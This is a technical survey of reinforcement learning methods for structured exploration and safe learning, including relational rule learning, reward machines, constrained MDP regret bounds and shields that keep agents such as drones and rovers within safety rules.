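In an idealised run, a robot has to build a tower and starts with no rules. It grabs a cube and learns that grabbing an object puts it in the hand. It then tries to put the cube on a ball, but the cube rolls off, and the robot wrongly concludes that anything it puts down ends up on the table. Only one experience supports this rule, so the robot keeps testing it. A few steps later, it puts a cube on another cube and replaces the false rule with two new ones, one for balls and one for other objects. After seven actions, it knows what every action will do in its current state. But it has seen stacking succeed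 only once, so it can't yet rely on stacking in a plan. It picks up objects to create situations in which it can test the remaining rules, and the tower is complete after twelve actions.

In the experiments, the robot had up to 100 actions per round and kept its experience between rounds. When the objects changed every round, both versions of REX performed almost optimally after two rounds. An agent that learned the same kind of rules but used epsilon-greedy exploration needed three or four rounds to do as well. Agents without variables in their rules, including a version of the original E3, did not improve. Most of the benefit therefore came from using rules with variables, and counting the rules' contexts made learning faster.

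Lang and colleagues prove a guarantee for REX similar to that of R-MAX, but the proof assumes an ideal rule learner and an exact planner. Their working system uses heuristics for both, so the guarantee does not fully apply to it.

### Setting goals and learning from failure

REX identifies which rules need more testing, but it tends to test them nearby. In *GLIB*, Chitnis, Silver and colleagues (2021) criticise earlier methods of this kind for exploring cautiously and leaving distant regions unvisited. In their alternative, goal-literal babbling, the agent chooses random goals and tries to reach them. A literal is a single fact, such as *on*(a, b). The task gives no reward, and the agent only has to learn an accurate model of what its actions do.

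One of their test environments, Keys and Doors, is a grid of locked rooms with keys lying around. The agent explores it as follows:

1. It picks a goal made of one or two facts, together with an action to take once it gets there. For example, the goal might be "be at a place where there is a key", and the action "pick up the key".
2. It discards the goal if those facts have already been true together in some earlier state. It also discards goals that its current model classifies as impossible or as unaffected by any action.
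3. It uses the current model, however poor, to plan a route to the goal.
4. If it finds a plan, it follows it, takes the chosen action and updates the model with what happened.
5. If it finds no plan after a set number of goals, it takes a random action.

At first, the model predicts that no action does anything, so the agent can't plan and moves at random. After one successful move, the agent infers the false rule that it can move anywhere. This rule lets it plan a trip to a key, and it learns another rule by picking up the key. Later, its plan to enter a locked room fails, so it corrects the first rule to allow moves only into unlocked rooms.

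Planning with a faulty model usually causes trouble because errors add up over a long plan. Chitnis and colleagues argue that this matters much less when the purpose is to explore, since a plan that fails provides the data needed to correct the model. The harmful error is a model that wrongly rules out a goal the agent could reach. The random actions are meant to help the agent recover from that error.

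Under three conditions, the agent provably never gets permanently stuck in one part of the environment and learns a model that converges to the true one. The rule learner must find the right probabilities given enough data, the planner must return only plans with a minimum chance of success under the model, and a random agent would have to keep returning to every reachable state. The test environments meet the last condition because each episode ends after a fixed number of steps and a new one begins. The proof sets no limit on how long convergence takes.

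GLIB can use goals with variables ("hold some key") or goals about particular objects ("hold the green key"). Chitnis and colleagues compared both versions with REX, three other exploration methods and random actions in six domains. They tested the learned models on planning problems whose goals contained at least three facts, more than any goal the agent could set itself while exploring. In every domain, one of the two versions of GLIB solved the most problems. In Keys and Doors, GLIB needed up to a hundred times less experience than the other methods, probably because getting through a door requires a particular sequence of steps and GLIB often picks goals on the other side.

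### Dividing a task into stages

REX and GLIB learn how the environment works, but symbols can also describe the structure of the task. Suppose a drone has to photograph a bridge, then a station, and then return to its base, where it receives a reward of 1. The best move from a given cell depends on which photographs it already has. An ordinary learner that treats each combination of cell and stage as a separate state has to relearn the route to the station for each stage.

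In 2018, Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines to avoid this duplication. A reward machine is an automaton that outputs a reward on each transition. The drone's machine has one state for each stage: *needs bridge*, *needs station* and *needs base*. The designer gives the agent the whole machine, so the agent can work out which transition and reward any event would have triggered at any stage.

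The agent keeps a separate table of Q-values for each machine state $u$. After a single step from $s$ to $s'$, it updates all of them:

$$Q_u(s,a) \leftarrow Q_u(s,a) + \alpha\left[r_u + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{u'}(s',a') - Q_u(s,a)\right] \quad \text{for every } u$$

Here $r_u$ is the reward that the machine would have given if it had been in $u$, and $u'$ is the state it would have moved to. If the drone reaches the station before it has photographed the bridge, the step does not advance its current task, but in *needs station* the same step would have completed a stage. If the base is three moves away and $\gamma = 0.9$, the best value at the station in *needs base* is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The agent can therefore move its estimate for the step in *needs station* towards $0.9 \times 0.81 \approx 0.73$, even though it has not reached that stage on this flight. Q-learning allows this because the update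 does not depend on why the agent took the action.

The environment must respond to the agent's actions in the same way at every stage, unless the state description includes whatever differs. For example, if the drone had to collect a heavy crate at the bridge, flights without the crate would give misleading estimates for flights with it.

Toro Icarte and colleagues' algorithm is guaranteed to converge to the best policy for the whole task when it stores its values in a table. Options lack this guarantee, because an option that ends at the bridge may learn the quickest way there and arrive on the wrong side for the flight to the station.

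Complicated tasks are easier to write as formulas than as automata. Mohammadhosein Hasanbeig, Alessandro Abate and Daniel Kroening start from an LTL formula, which a program translates into an automaton. The agent learns in the product of the environment and the automaton, and receives a reward when the automaton reaches an accepting state, one that counts towards satisfying the formula. The agent needs no model of the environment because it only has to track the automaton's state while it acts. One experience can again update the values for every automaton state.

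A formula can also describe a task that never ends. The formula

$$\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,\textit{bridge} \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,\textit{base}$$

requires the drone to keep returning to both places forever. In Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening's scheme, the drone earns a reward for each place it has not yet visited in the current round, and a new round begins once it has visited both.

The aim is to satisfy the formula with the highest probability, but discounting can make the agent prefer a faster route that is less likely to succeed. Take the formula $\neg\textit{crash}\;\mathbf{U}\;\textit{delivered}$, with a reward of 1 for delivery. One route takes five moves and succeeds 80% of the time, while another takes fifteen and always succeeds. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the risky route is worth 0.52 and the safe one 0.23. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the values are 0.77 and 0.87, so the agent prefers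 the safe route. The discount factor therefore has to be close enough to 1 for the task.

### Where should preconditions go?

An agent also wastes a lot of experience on actions that cannot work, such as closing a gripper on empty air. If the designer knows an action's preconditions, the agent does not have to discover them. *Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL* (Oswald, Deuser and Bräunl, 2026) compared three ways of using this knowledge. The paper's rules cover actions that change something other than the agent's position. For example, a robot arm may grasp a block only if its fingers are open, it is not holding anything and it has reached the block.

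- The *verifier* leaves training unchanged. Afterwards, it blocks actions whose preconditions do not hold. If the network proposes no such action and exactly one is possible, the verifier carries it out.
- The *enforcer* uses the rules during training as well and performs these actions itself as soon as their preconditions hold, so the network only has to learn where to go.
- The *learner* trains part of the network to imitate the rules and then acts without them.

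In a maze task, the agent had to take a key out of a box, unlock a door, put the key down and pick up a ball in the next room. It could see only a seven-by-seven area in front of it and received a reward only at the end. The baseline was a standard policy gradient method with a bonus for unfamiliar observations. In another task, a taxi had to collect and deliver passengers on a 741-node map of Astoria, in New York City. The taxi task had no baseline because the taxi's network learned only to navigate and needed the rules for pick-up and drop-off.

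| Use of the rules | Success in the maze | Success on new taxi trips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% ± 6.1 | – |
| Verifier | 90.0% ± 8.4 | 70.8% ± 2.2 |
| Enforcer | 98.2% ± 0.3 | 68.4% ± 4.4 |
| Learner | 93.8% ± 7.3 | 64.0% ± 2.1 |

Only the enforcer's gain in the maze is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The verifier helped little there because it couldn't take the agent to places that the trained network never learned to reach. On the taxi trips, the verifier and the enforcer performed about equally well, while the learner did worse despite six times as much training. In a third task, where a robot arm had to pick up a block, the baseline already succeeded about 97% of the time. The enforcer and the learner reached that level after roughly 100,000 steps, while the baseline took 250,000.

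These results support using correct rules during training, but preconditions alone do not account for the gains. A precondition specifies when an action is possible, while the enforcer also selects that action for the agent. This works in these tasks because possible actions are usually useful. Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that choosing among many possible actions would be harder.

### When the symbols are wrong or incomplete

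All these methods need less experience because they treat different situations as the same, so they fail when a difference matters. REX had this problem in Triangle Tireworld, where an agent drives between cities and can get stranded with a flat tyre and no spare. Getting stranded was rare, so two experiences were too few to learn what caused it. Lang and colleagues report that the agents became confident in their models too early, and that this hurt the relational ones most because they applied their mistaken rules more widely. A higher threshold might have helped, but it would have required more exploration.

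No threshold helps if the agent lacks a predicate it needs. Suppose the delivery drone has predicates for buildings but none for wind. It flies north past a building twice on a calm day. REX then treats all such moves as known, even on a windy day, so the drone doesn't investigate them. If the wind pushes it into a building, the drone can lower the rule's probability of success, but it can't learn to avoid the move only when it's windy.

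GLIB also needs enough predicates to keep setting new goals. In Triangle Tireworld, there were so few that the agent soon saw almost every combination of two facts with variables and had no new goals of that kind left to set. Goals about particular objects worked much better there, because the agent could still aim for a city it had not visited.

A wrong precondition can be even harder to correct. Oswald and colleagues require their rules to be sound, meaning that any action a rule allows has its expected effect. This excludes rules that are too loose but not ones that are too strict. If a rule wrongly requires a key for an unlocked door, the enforcer will never try that door without one, so no experience can contradict the rule. An agent that learns its own action mask from data can wrongly rule out actions in the same way. GLIB is partly protected because its random actions can include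 ones that its model predicts will do nothing.

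## Why does exploration conflict with safety?

The random actions that keep GLIB from getting stuck can also break the robot, and R-MAX would fly the drone north from 4A simply because it hadn't done so often enough. The conflict can be set out as an argument:

1. To find the best policy, an agent needs evidence about actions it has not tried.
2. For some actions, the only way to get this evidence is to try them.
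3. Some of these trials do lasting harm.
4. Therefore, an agent without prior knowledge cannot be sure of both finding the best policy and avoiding all harm.

The conclusion follows because two environments can look identical until the agent takes one particular action. Suppose a button gives a large reward in one environment and destroys the agent in the other. Without prior knowledge, the agent has the same experience in both until it presses the button, so it is equally likely to ever press it in either one. Pressing the button risks destruction, while never pressing it risks missing the best policy. Choosing at random only divides the risk between these two failures.

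### What it takes to clear an untried action

Suppose an agent has 1,000 steps. A familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 per step, while an untried one gives 1 but may do harm. If the untried action is harmless, the agent misses 500 in total reward by never taking it.

The designer might allow the untried action once the agent can conclude with 95% confidence that the action does harm less than once in 100 tries. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100, the chance of $n$ harmless trials in a row would be $0.99^n$. This first falls below 5% at $n = 299$, so the agent needs 299 trials without an accident. The trials don't reduce the agent's reward, since each earns 1 instead of 0.5, but they are risky. If the true rate is 1 in 100, an agent that sets out to make 299 trials has a 95% chance of doing harm in at least one of them.

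The untried action does worse if an accident ends the run. With a rate of 1 in 100, an agent that always takes it collects about 99 on average before its accident, compared with 500 for the familiar action. The untried action does better only if accidents are rarer than about 1 in 630. To be 95% confident that they are, the agent would need almost 1,900 trials without an accident, but it has only 1,000 steps. Trials alone therefore can't show in time that the action is safe enough, so the agent needs another kind of evidence.

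### Evidence from elsewhere

The agent needs no evidence about untried actions if the familiar action already gives the highest possible reward, because no other action could beat it. This is rare, so most attempts to avoid the conflict involve challenging the claim that some evidence comes only from trying an action.

An agent can have accidents in a simulator without causing real damage, but programmers can only simulate a hazard, such as wind, if they already know about it. Observation from a distance can also replace some trials. For example, a satellite can measure the slopes on Mars before a rover drives on them.

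Demonstrations let the agent use what someone else knows. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, describe Mentee, an agent that explores only by handing control to a mentor, such as a human pilot. It does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it collects at least as much reward as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. The mentor should be someone who can be trusted not to cause the harm in question, but doesn't need to be an expert.

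This guarantee is weaker than finding the best policy. If no pilot ever flies between two particular towers, Mentee may never learn that flying between them is the fastest route. Kosoy's agent, which Cohen and colleagues also discuss, is stricter and takes an action in a given state only if it has seen the mentor take it there. Its total regret stays finite, but only if the mentor always has some chance of picking the best action. A teacher could instead block dangerous actions as they come up. Cohen and colleagues prefer this when the teacher can recognise the danger. They doubt that a teacher always can, since people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions only because they would never think of trying them.

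The agent can also generalise from similar states. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, give each state $s$ a safety value $r(s)$ that must stay above a threshold $h$. The agent doesn't know these values in advance but can measure them, with some noise, in the states it visits. It does know that the value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If $l(s')$ is a cautious lower estimate of the value at a safe state $s'$, then another state $s$ at distance $d(s,s')$ must also be safe whenever

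$$l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h$$

For example, if the lower estimate is 6, the threshold is 0 and the value changes by at most 2 per metre, everything within 3 metres is safe. The algorithm, SafeMDP, goes to such a state only if it can get there and back through other safe states. It then takes a new measurement, which may let it certify states further away as safe.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeMDP never enters an unsafe state and still explores everything it could reach safely. The proof assumes a safe starting point, known and deterministic movement, and a safety value that varies smoothly. They write that the task is impossible without prior knowledge of the safety value. The proof does not cover a safe region that lies beyond an unsafe strip, and the agent will not find the best policy if it runs through that region.

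Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a 120 by 70 metre map of Martian terrain, where a simulated rover had to avoid climbing slopes steeper than 30 degrees. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area. A random explorer attempted an unsafe climb, and a version of SafeMDP that did not check for a way back got stuck. The test was less strict than the theorem because it used a fixed margin of error that aims at safety for each step, not for the whole run. The researchers also had to tune the model to get both safety and good coverage, partly because of the map's limited resolution. The smoothness assumption is a bigger worry for a drone, because the wind can change abruptly at the corner of a building.

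In each case, the agent avoids a dangerous trial because someone has supplied knowledge in another form. The argument still holds, but only for what this knowledge doesn't cover.

### When there is no way back

A mistake matters much less if the agent can recover from it. The usual assumption, known as ergodicity, is that it always can. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) drops this assumption and defines safety as the ability to return. Someone may recall the agent to its home state at any time, perhaps because fuel is running low. A policy is $\delta$-safe if the agent can then get home with probability at least $\delta$.

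This probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about its environment. Suppose a drone has two maps of a canyon and considers them equally likely. One shows the way out upstream, the other shows it downstream, and a wrong turn is fatal. Entering the canyon is unsafe even though a way out certainly exists, because the drone doesn't know which way to turn.

Under this definition, a list of safe states is not always enough. If a corridor traps the drone on 1% of crossings, the drone has a 99% chance of getting through once, which meets a safety level of 0.98, but only a 37% chance of still being free after a hundred crossings. Whether the corridor belongs on the list therefore depends on how often the policy uses it.

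Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method is known and there is probably none. Their algorithm therefore enforces a stricter condition that is easier to check, at the price of also ruling out some safe policies. They ran it for 15,000 steps on simulated Martian terrain, with 20-metre squares in an area of 2 by 1 kilometres. The rover could not climb more than 5 degrees but could descend much steeper slopes, so it could enter craters that it couldn't leave. They measured learning by how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain fell:

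| Required chance of return | Fall in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| no requirement | 3,214 |

The unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least, so some caution helped exploration here. But among the cautious rovers, safety and exploration still conflicted. Accepting a 30% risk of being unable to return, instead of 2%, let a rover learn almost five times as much. These figures come from one stretch of terrain, and the trade-off could differ elsewhere.

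Cohen and colleagues prove a much more general result about irreversible harm. It concerns asymptotically optimal agents, which eventually act as well as anyone could from their current position. This standard is modest in that even an agent in a trap can meet it by making the best of the trap, but the agent has to meet it in every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that such an agent can exist, at least if it only looks a limited distance ahead.

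According to the theorem, if the environment contains no "heaven", where the agent could collect nearly the maximum reward forever, then with probability 1 every conceivable event either happens or becomes inaccessible. One such event is the agent's destruction. If destruction becomes inaccessible, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world normally has some way of destroying itself.

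The proof starts by supposing that an asymptotically optimal agent jumps off a roof 999 times and then never again, although it keeps having the chance. There is another computable environment that is identical except that the thousandth jump leads to maximum reward forever. The agent would have the same experience there, so it would also stop at 999 jumps and miss this reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal after all. The agent must therefore try everything infinitely often, provided that the opportunity keeps recurring. If some course of action has a chance of at least $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent each time, the chance that it survives $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which falls to zero.

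The theorem doesn't specify when the destruction happens, and "incapacitated" can describe a harmless situation. Cohen and colleagues concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program that cannot destroy itself. More importantly, the proof assumes that the agent must do well in absurd environments, such as the one with the thousandth jump. A designer can rule out these environments or accept an agent that isn't asymptotically optimal.

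A Bayesian agent, which weighs possible environments by their probability, may make this compromise by itself. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent believes there is a 25% chance that the second action gives 1 from the start and a 50% chance that it always gives 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, trying the second action once at the start is worthwhile because it raises the expected average reward from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. But after a failed try at step 100, the probability that the action always gives 0 is about 99%. Another try would lower the expected average reward below 0.46, so the agent stops trying. This is sensible given its beliefs, though it may miss the better action forever.

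### Counting lost reward and broken limits

If some harm is unavoidable, a designer will want to know how much of it learning requires. Most studies of this question use the constrained MDP, where the expected total cost must stay within a budget $d$. They also divide learning into $K$ episodes of $H$ steps and reset the environment before each episode. Resetting removes most of the irreversibility, as if a crashed drone were replaced before the next flight.

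Efroni and colleagues measure performance with two totals. Let $\pi_k$ be the policy in episode $k$, with expected reward $V_r^{\pi_k}$ and expected cost $V_c^{\pi_k}$, and let $V_r^*$ be the expected reward of the best policy within the budget. Then

$$\text{reward regret} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[V_r^* - V_r^{\pi_k}\right]_+ \qquad \text{violation regret} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[V_c^{\pi_k} - d\,\right]_+$$

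where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Reward regret also needs the bracket, because a policy that breaks the limit can earn more than the best permitted one.

The OptCMDP algorithm estimates the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from experience and calculates a margin of error for each. It then chooses the policy that would be best if the true values were as favourable as those margins allow. As a result, it underestimates the cost of unfamiliar actions and tries some that exceed the cost limit.

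Both kinds of regret grow at most like $\sqrt{K}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The square root comes from the margins of error, which shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ visits. If the violation in episode $k$ is $1/\sqrt{k}$, the total after $K$ episodes is roughly $2\sqrt{K}$, so the agent keeps breaking the limit, but by less and less on average. After 10,000 episodes, the total is about 200, or 0.02 per episode.

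The full bounds are much larger because they also depend on the size of the problem. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) restates OptCMDP's bound as $H^2\sqrt{S^3AK}$ for $S$ states and $A$ actions. With 100 cells, four actions and flights of 20 steps, this is $800{,}000\sqrt{K}$, leaving out constants and logarithms. If each step costs at most 1, no flight can exceed its budget by more than 20, so the bound only drops below the worst possible total after about 1.6 billion flights. The bound proves that the agent eventually learns to respect the limit, but it doesn't predict how much harm a real drone would do.

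### Penalties and Lagrange multipliers

OptCMDP has to solve a large optimisation problem before every episode, which becomes impractical when there are many states. A cheaper method subtracts a penalty from the reward, so that the agent maximises

$$r - \lambda c$$

for some number $\lambda$. This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one, but the right $\lambda$ is hard to choose. Take the driver from earlier, who has a fast road that uses 2 units of energy, a slow road that uses none, and a limit of 1 on average. Suppose the fast road earns a reward of 1 and the slow road earns nothing. With the penalty, the fast road is worth $1 - 2\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is below 0.5, the driver always takes the fast road and breaks the limit. If it is above 0.5, the driver always takes the slow road and wastes the allowance. At exactly 0.5, the two roads are worth the same, so the penalty doesn't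 tell the driver to toss a coin, which is the best permitted policy.

The primal-dual methods mentioned earlier, also called Lagrangian methods, adjust this penalty during learning. The number $\lambda$ is then called a Lagrange multiplier, and the agent updates it after each episode:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \left[\lambda + \eta\,(\text{estimated cost} - d)\right]_+$$

The step size $\eta$ determines how quickly the multiplier reacts. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0 and $\eta$ is 0.2. The driver takes the fast road in the first three episodes, and $\lambda$ rises to 0.6. In the fourth, the driver takes the slow road and $\lambda$ falls to 0.4, so the fast road looks better again. From then on, the driver alternates between the two roads.

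After 1,000 episodes, the driver has taken the fast road 501 times and exceeded the limit by 1 each time, so the violation regret is 501. But if the unused allowance from the slow episodes counts as a negative violation, the signed total is 2. In this example, the multiplier always equals $\eta$ times the signed total. Keeping the multiplier small therefore keeps the signed total small, but it does not limit how often the driver breaks the rule.

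Efroni and colleagues found the same weakness in the theory. For their two Lagrangian algorithms, they could prove a $\sqrt{K}$ bound only on the signed total, where cautious episodes cancel out violations. They believe this is a limitation of the method, not just of their proof. Cancellation may be acceptable for a limit on average energy use, but not for a limit on drug doses, because one patient's unusually mild treatment does not make up for another's overdose.

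The agent also commits violations while it is learning. In Efroni and colleagues' algorithms, the multiplier starts at zero, so the agent initially ignores the cost. In their theory, the step size $\eta$ shrinks in longer runs, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so the number of episodes needed to reach a given multiplier grows like $\sqrt{K}$. Starting with a large multiplier would make the agent avoid the costs it has already learned about. But if it estimates that an unfamiliar cell has zero cost, the penalty there is zero for any multiplier. To avoid violations while it learns, the agent has to overestimate unfamiliar costs.

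### Starting from a policy known to be safe

An agent that overestimates every unfamiliar cost may find that no policy appears to fit the budget. Liu and colleagues therefore give it a safe policy to start from, which is known to cost $c_0$, less than the budget $d$. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, works as follows:

1. It follows the safe policy until it has enough data to confirm, even with overestimated costs, that this policy leaves part of the budget unused.
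2. It then considers every policy whose overestimated cost is within the budget.
3. From these, it picks the policy with the highest reward, after adding a bonus for unfamiliar actions.

With high probability, no policy it uses exceeds the budget, so its violation regret is zero. Its reward regret still grows like $\sqrt{K}$, but with an extra factor of $1/(d - c_0)$. An agent with a tenth of the safety margin $d - c_0$ can therefore lose ten times as much reward.

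A larger margin lets the agent experiment more often. Suppose a flight of 20 steps can cost at most 20 and the budget is 1. If the safe policy costs 0.5, the agent can follow a completely unknown policy on about 2.6% of flights and still be certain that the expected cost is within the budget. If the safe policy costs 0.95, it can do so on only about 0.26%.

An agent with "zero violation" can therefore still do harm. The drone may do the worst thing possible on the flights where it experiments, as long as these flights are rare enough. The method also cannot enforce a budget of zero, because it needs a policy that does less harm than the budget allows, and no policy can do less than zero harm. The result fits the original argument, because the agent starts with prior knowledge and is allowed to do some harm.

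*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) argues that an agent needs a safe starting policy if the constraint must always hold. Without one, the agent has to choose its first actions with no data, and any of them might violate the constraint. Bura and colleagues also implemented OptPess-LP, which Liu and colleagues had not tested. They found that it followed the starting policy for long stretches and learned little, because its cautious cost estimates outweighed its bonus for exploring.

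Their own algorithm, DOPE, also overestimates costs but is optimistic in two ways. It adds a reward bonus for unfamiliar actions and assumes the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data. This lowers the bound on reward regret by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$, or ten for 100 states, still with no violation. Bura and colleagues report that DOPE easily outperformed the earlier methods in simulations. The combination makes sense because an agent held back by caution about costs needs a strong incentive to explore.

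Sometimes a designer knows that a policy with cost $c_0$ exists but doesn't know which policy it is. For this case, Liu and colleagues propose a Lagrangian algorithm that lowers the budget at first and gradually restores it. Its total violation stays below a constant, however long learning lasts. But this total is again signed, so later caution can offset earlier violations.

| Algorithm | Prior knowledge | Violation in total |
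|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | some policy meets the limit | grows like $\sqrt{K}$, no cancellation |
| Efroni and colleagues' Lagrangian methods | some policy stays strictly below the limit | grows like $\sqrt{K}$, with cancellation |
| Liu and colleagues' Lagrangian method | the cost of such a policy | bounded, with cancellation |
| OptPess-LP and DOPE | such a policy and its cost | zero, with high probability |

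Reward regret grows like $\sqrt{K}$ for all of these algorithms, at least as a signed total.

### Limits that change during learning

These bounds assume that the transition probabilities and costs stay the same. If the wind changes with the seasons, a route that was safe in spring may not be in autumn. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a multi-armed bandit, a simpler setting with one state, where the agent chooses among the same actions in each of $T$ rounds.

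Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009 that if constraints can change arbitrarily, no algorithm can guarantee that both reward regret and constraint violation grow more slowly than $T$. In the worst case, the agent's average regret or its average violation does not approach zero. Some recent algorithms therefore target only a fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the best possible reward, where $\rho$ is the margin by which some strategy always satisfies the constraints, so a margin of 0.25 gives a target of 20%.

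Stradi and colleagues instead measure how much the constraints change. Their measure $C$ is the total distance, over all rounds, between each round's average constraint values and one fixed set of values, chosen to make this total as small as possible. If the agent learns after each round what constraint values every action would have produced, both reward regret and violation grow at most like $\sqrt{T} + C$, even though safe rounds do not offset unsafe ones in the violation total. When $C$ is no larger than $\sqrt{T}$, these guarantees are about as good as for constraints that never change. A related result from 2025 covers constrained MDPs, but there $C$ also includes changes in the rewards.

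An agent that has to try an action to learn its cost gets a weaker guarantee. Its constraint violation still grows at most like $\sqrt{T} + C$, but the bound on its reward regret rises to $\sqrt{T} + C\sqrt{T}$. With 10,000 rounds and $C = 100$, the second term is 10,000, equal to the number of rounds, so the bound guarantees nothing about reward. For about the first $\sqrt{T}$ rounds, or 100 in this case, the algorithm also tries all the actions equally often, including any that break the constraints.

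## How does a shield keep a learning agent within a rule, and what does it cost?

Even an algorithm with zero violation regret limits only an expected cost, so an agent that uses it can still crash now and then. A shield can enforce a rule at every step. It also needs prior knowledge, which the designer supplies as a model of each action's possible outcomes rather than as a safe starting policy.

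*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute a shield for a learning agent. Its main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Once a second, the agent sets the inflow valve to open or closed. It tries to keep the heater's energy use low, but must learn how this depends on the water level. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second. The outflow, which the agent can't control, is between 0 and 1 litre per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry. The valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds, because frequent switching wears it out.

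### Turning a rule into a list of permitted actions

In linear temporal logic, the requirement for opening the valve is

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big((\textit{closed} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\textit{open}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\,\textit{open} \wedge \mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\,\textit{open})\big)$$

If the valve is closed now and open at the next step, it must also be open at the two steps after that. A second formula has the same form for closing. The shield is then built as follows:

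1. A program translates the rules into an automaton. This automaton keeps track of how long the valve has had its current setting, and it counts any level below 1 litre or above 99 litres as a breach.
2. The designer writes the abstraction, a second automaton that lists which readings can follow which actions. With the valve open, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres per second. With the valve closed, it falls by 0 to 1 litre. The abstraction leaves out the heater, which has no effect on the rules.
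3. The program combines the two automata into a game between the agent and the environment. In each round, the environment picks a reading that the abstraction allows, and the agent then picks an action. The agent loses if it ever breaks a rule. The game contains no probabilities, so the environment can always make the worst possible move.
4. The program works backwards from the breaches. It marks every state from which the environment can force a breach in one step, whatever the agent does. It then marks every state from which the environment can force the game into a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The unmarked states are the winning region, where the agent can avoid a breach forever.
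5. In each state, the shield permits the actions that are certain to keep the game in the winning region.

The backward search lets the shield act early. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car that is driving towards a cliff and has to brake long before it reaches the edge.

For the tank, the search starts from the upper limit of 99 litres. If nothing flows out, an open valve can raise the level by 2 litres in a second. If the valve has to stay open for one more second, the level must therefore be at most 97 litres, and if it has to stay open for two, at most 95. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds, so the highest level at which it may do so is

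$$99 - 3 \times 2 = 93 \text{ litres}$$

At 94 litres, opening the valve would usually do no harm. The level would pass 99 only if the inflow stayed close to its maximum and almost nothing flowed out. The shield still blocks the action because the abstraction allows that combination of flows.

The lower limit is calculated in the same way. Once the agent closes the valve, it must stay closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres can flow out, so the level must be at least $1 + 3 = 4$ litres when the valve closes. The level never falls while the valve is open, because at least 1 litre flows in per second and at most 1 flows out. Between 4 and 93 litres, the agent can choose either setting once the valve has kept its current one for three seconds.

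The game for the tank has 602 states, and the program computed the shield in less than a second.

### Before or after the agent's choice

A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield checks the action the agent has chosen and, if it is unsafe, substitutes a safe one.

With a preemptive shield, the agent makes the final decision, but its learning algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden actions. Könighofer and colleagues point out that several common algorithms, including deep Q-learning, have versions that accept one. A post-posed shield works with any algorithm and can even protect an agent that has stopped learning, because the agent needs no information about the shield.

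The choice of substitute action affects exploration. In Alshiekh and colleagues' basic construction, the shield always uses the same substitute in a given state. Suppose a drone chooses among four directions at random, and the shield blocks north and east. With a preemptive shield, the drone flies south or west with equal probability. With a post-posed shield that always substitutes south, it flies south 75% of the time and west 25%. If the reward lies ten cells to the west and every cell has the same restrictions, the chance of flying straight there is about 1 in 1,000 with the preemptive shield and 1 in a million with the post-posed shield. A post-posed shield that picks its substitute at random from the safe actions would avoid this difference.

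Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent rank several actions instead of naming one. The shield then carries out the first safe action in the ranking. It chooses a different action only if all the ranked ones are unsafe.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) compared three designs in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*: replacing an unsafe action, changing it to the nearest safe one, and offering only safe actions. Their tasks were balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor. All three designs kept the agents safe, and replacement, the simplest, performed best on average over five learning algorithms. Both tasks involve stabilisation, so the ranking may not hold for tasks where the agent must find a distant reward.

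### Which action gets the credit?

When a post-posed shield replaces an action, the agent receives a reward for an action it did not choose. Suppose the tank holds 95 litres and the agent tries to open the valve, but the shield keeps it closed. The agent currently estimates the value of opening the valve at 2 and of keeping it closed at 1. The reward plus the discounted value of the next state is 1.

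The agent should use this result to update its estimate for the closed valve, because that is the action the shield carried out. If it leaves the estimate for opening at 2, it will keep trying to open the valve. The shield prevents any harm, but the agent would overestimate every state that leads to 95 litres, because Q-learning values a state by the best action in its table, even if the shield blocks that action.

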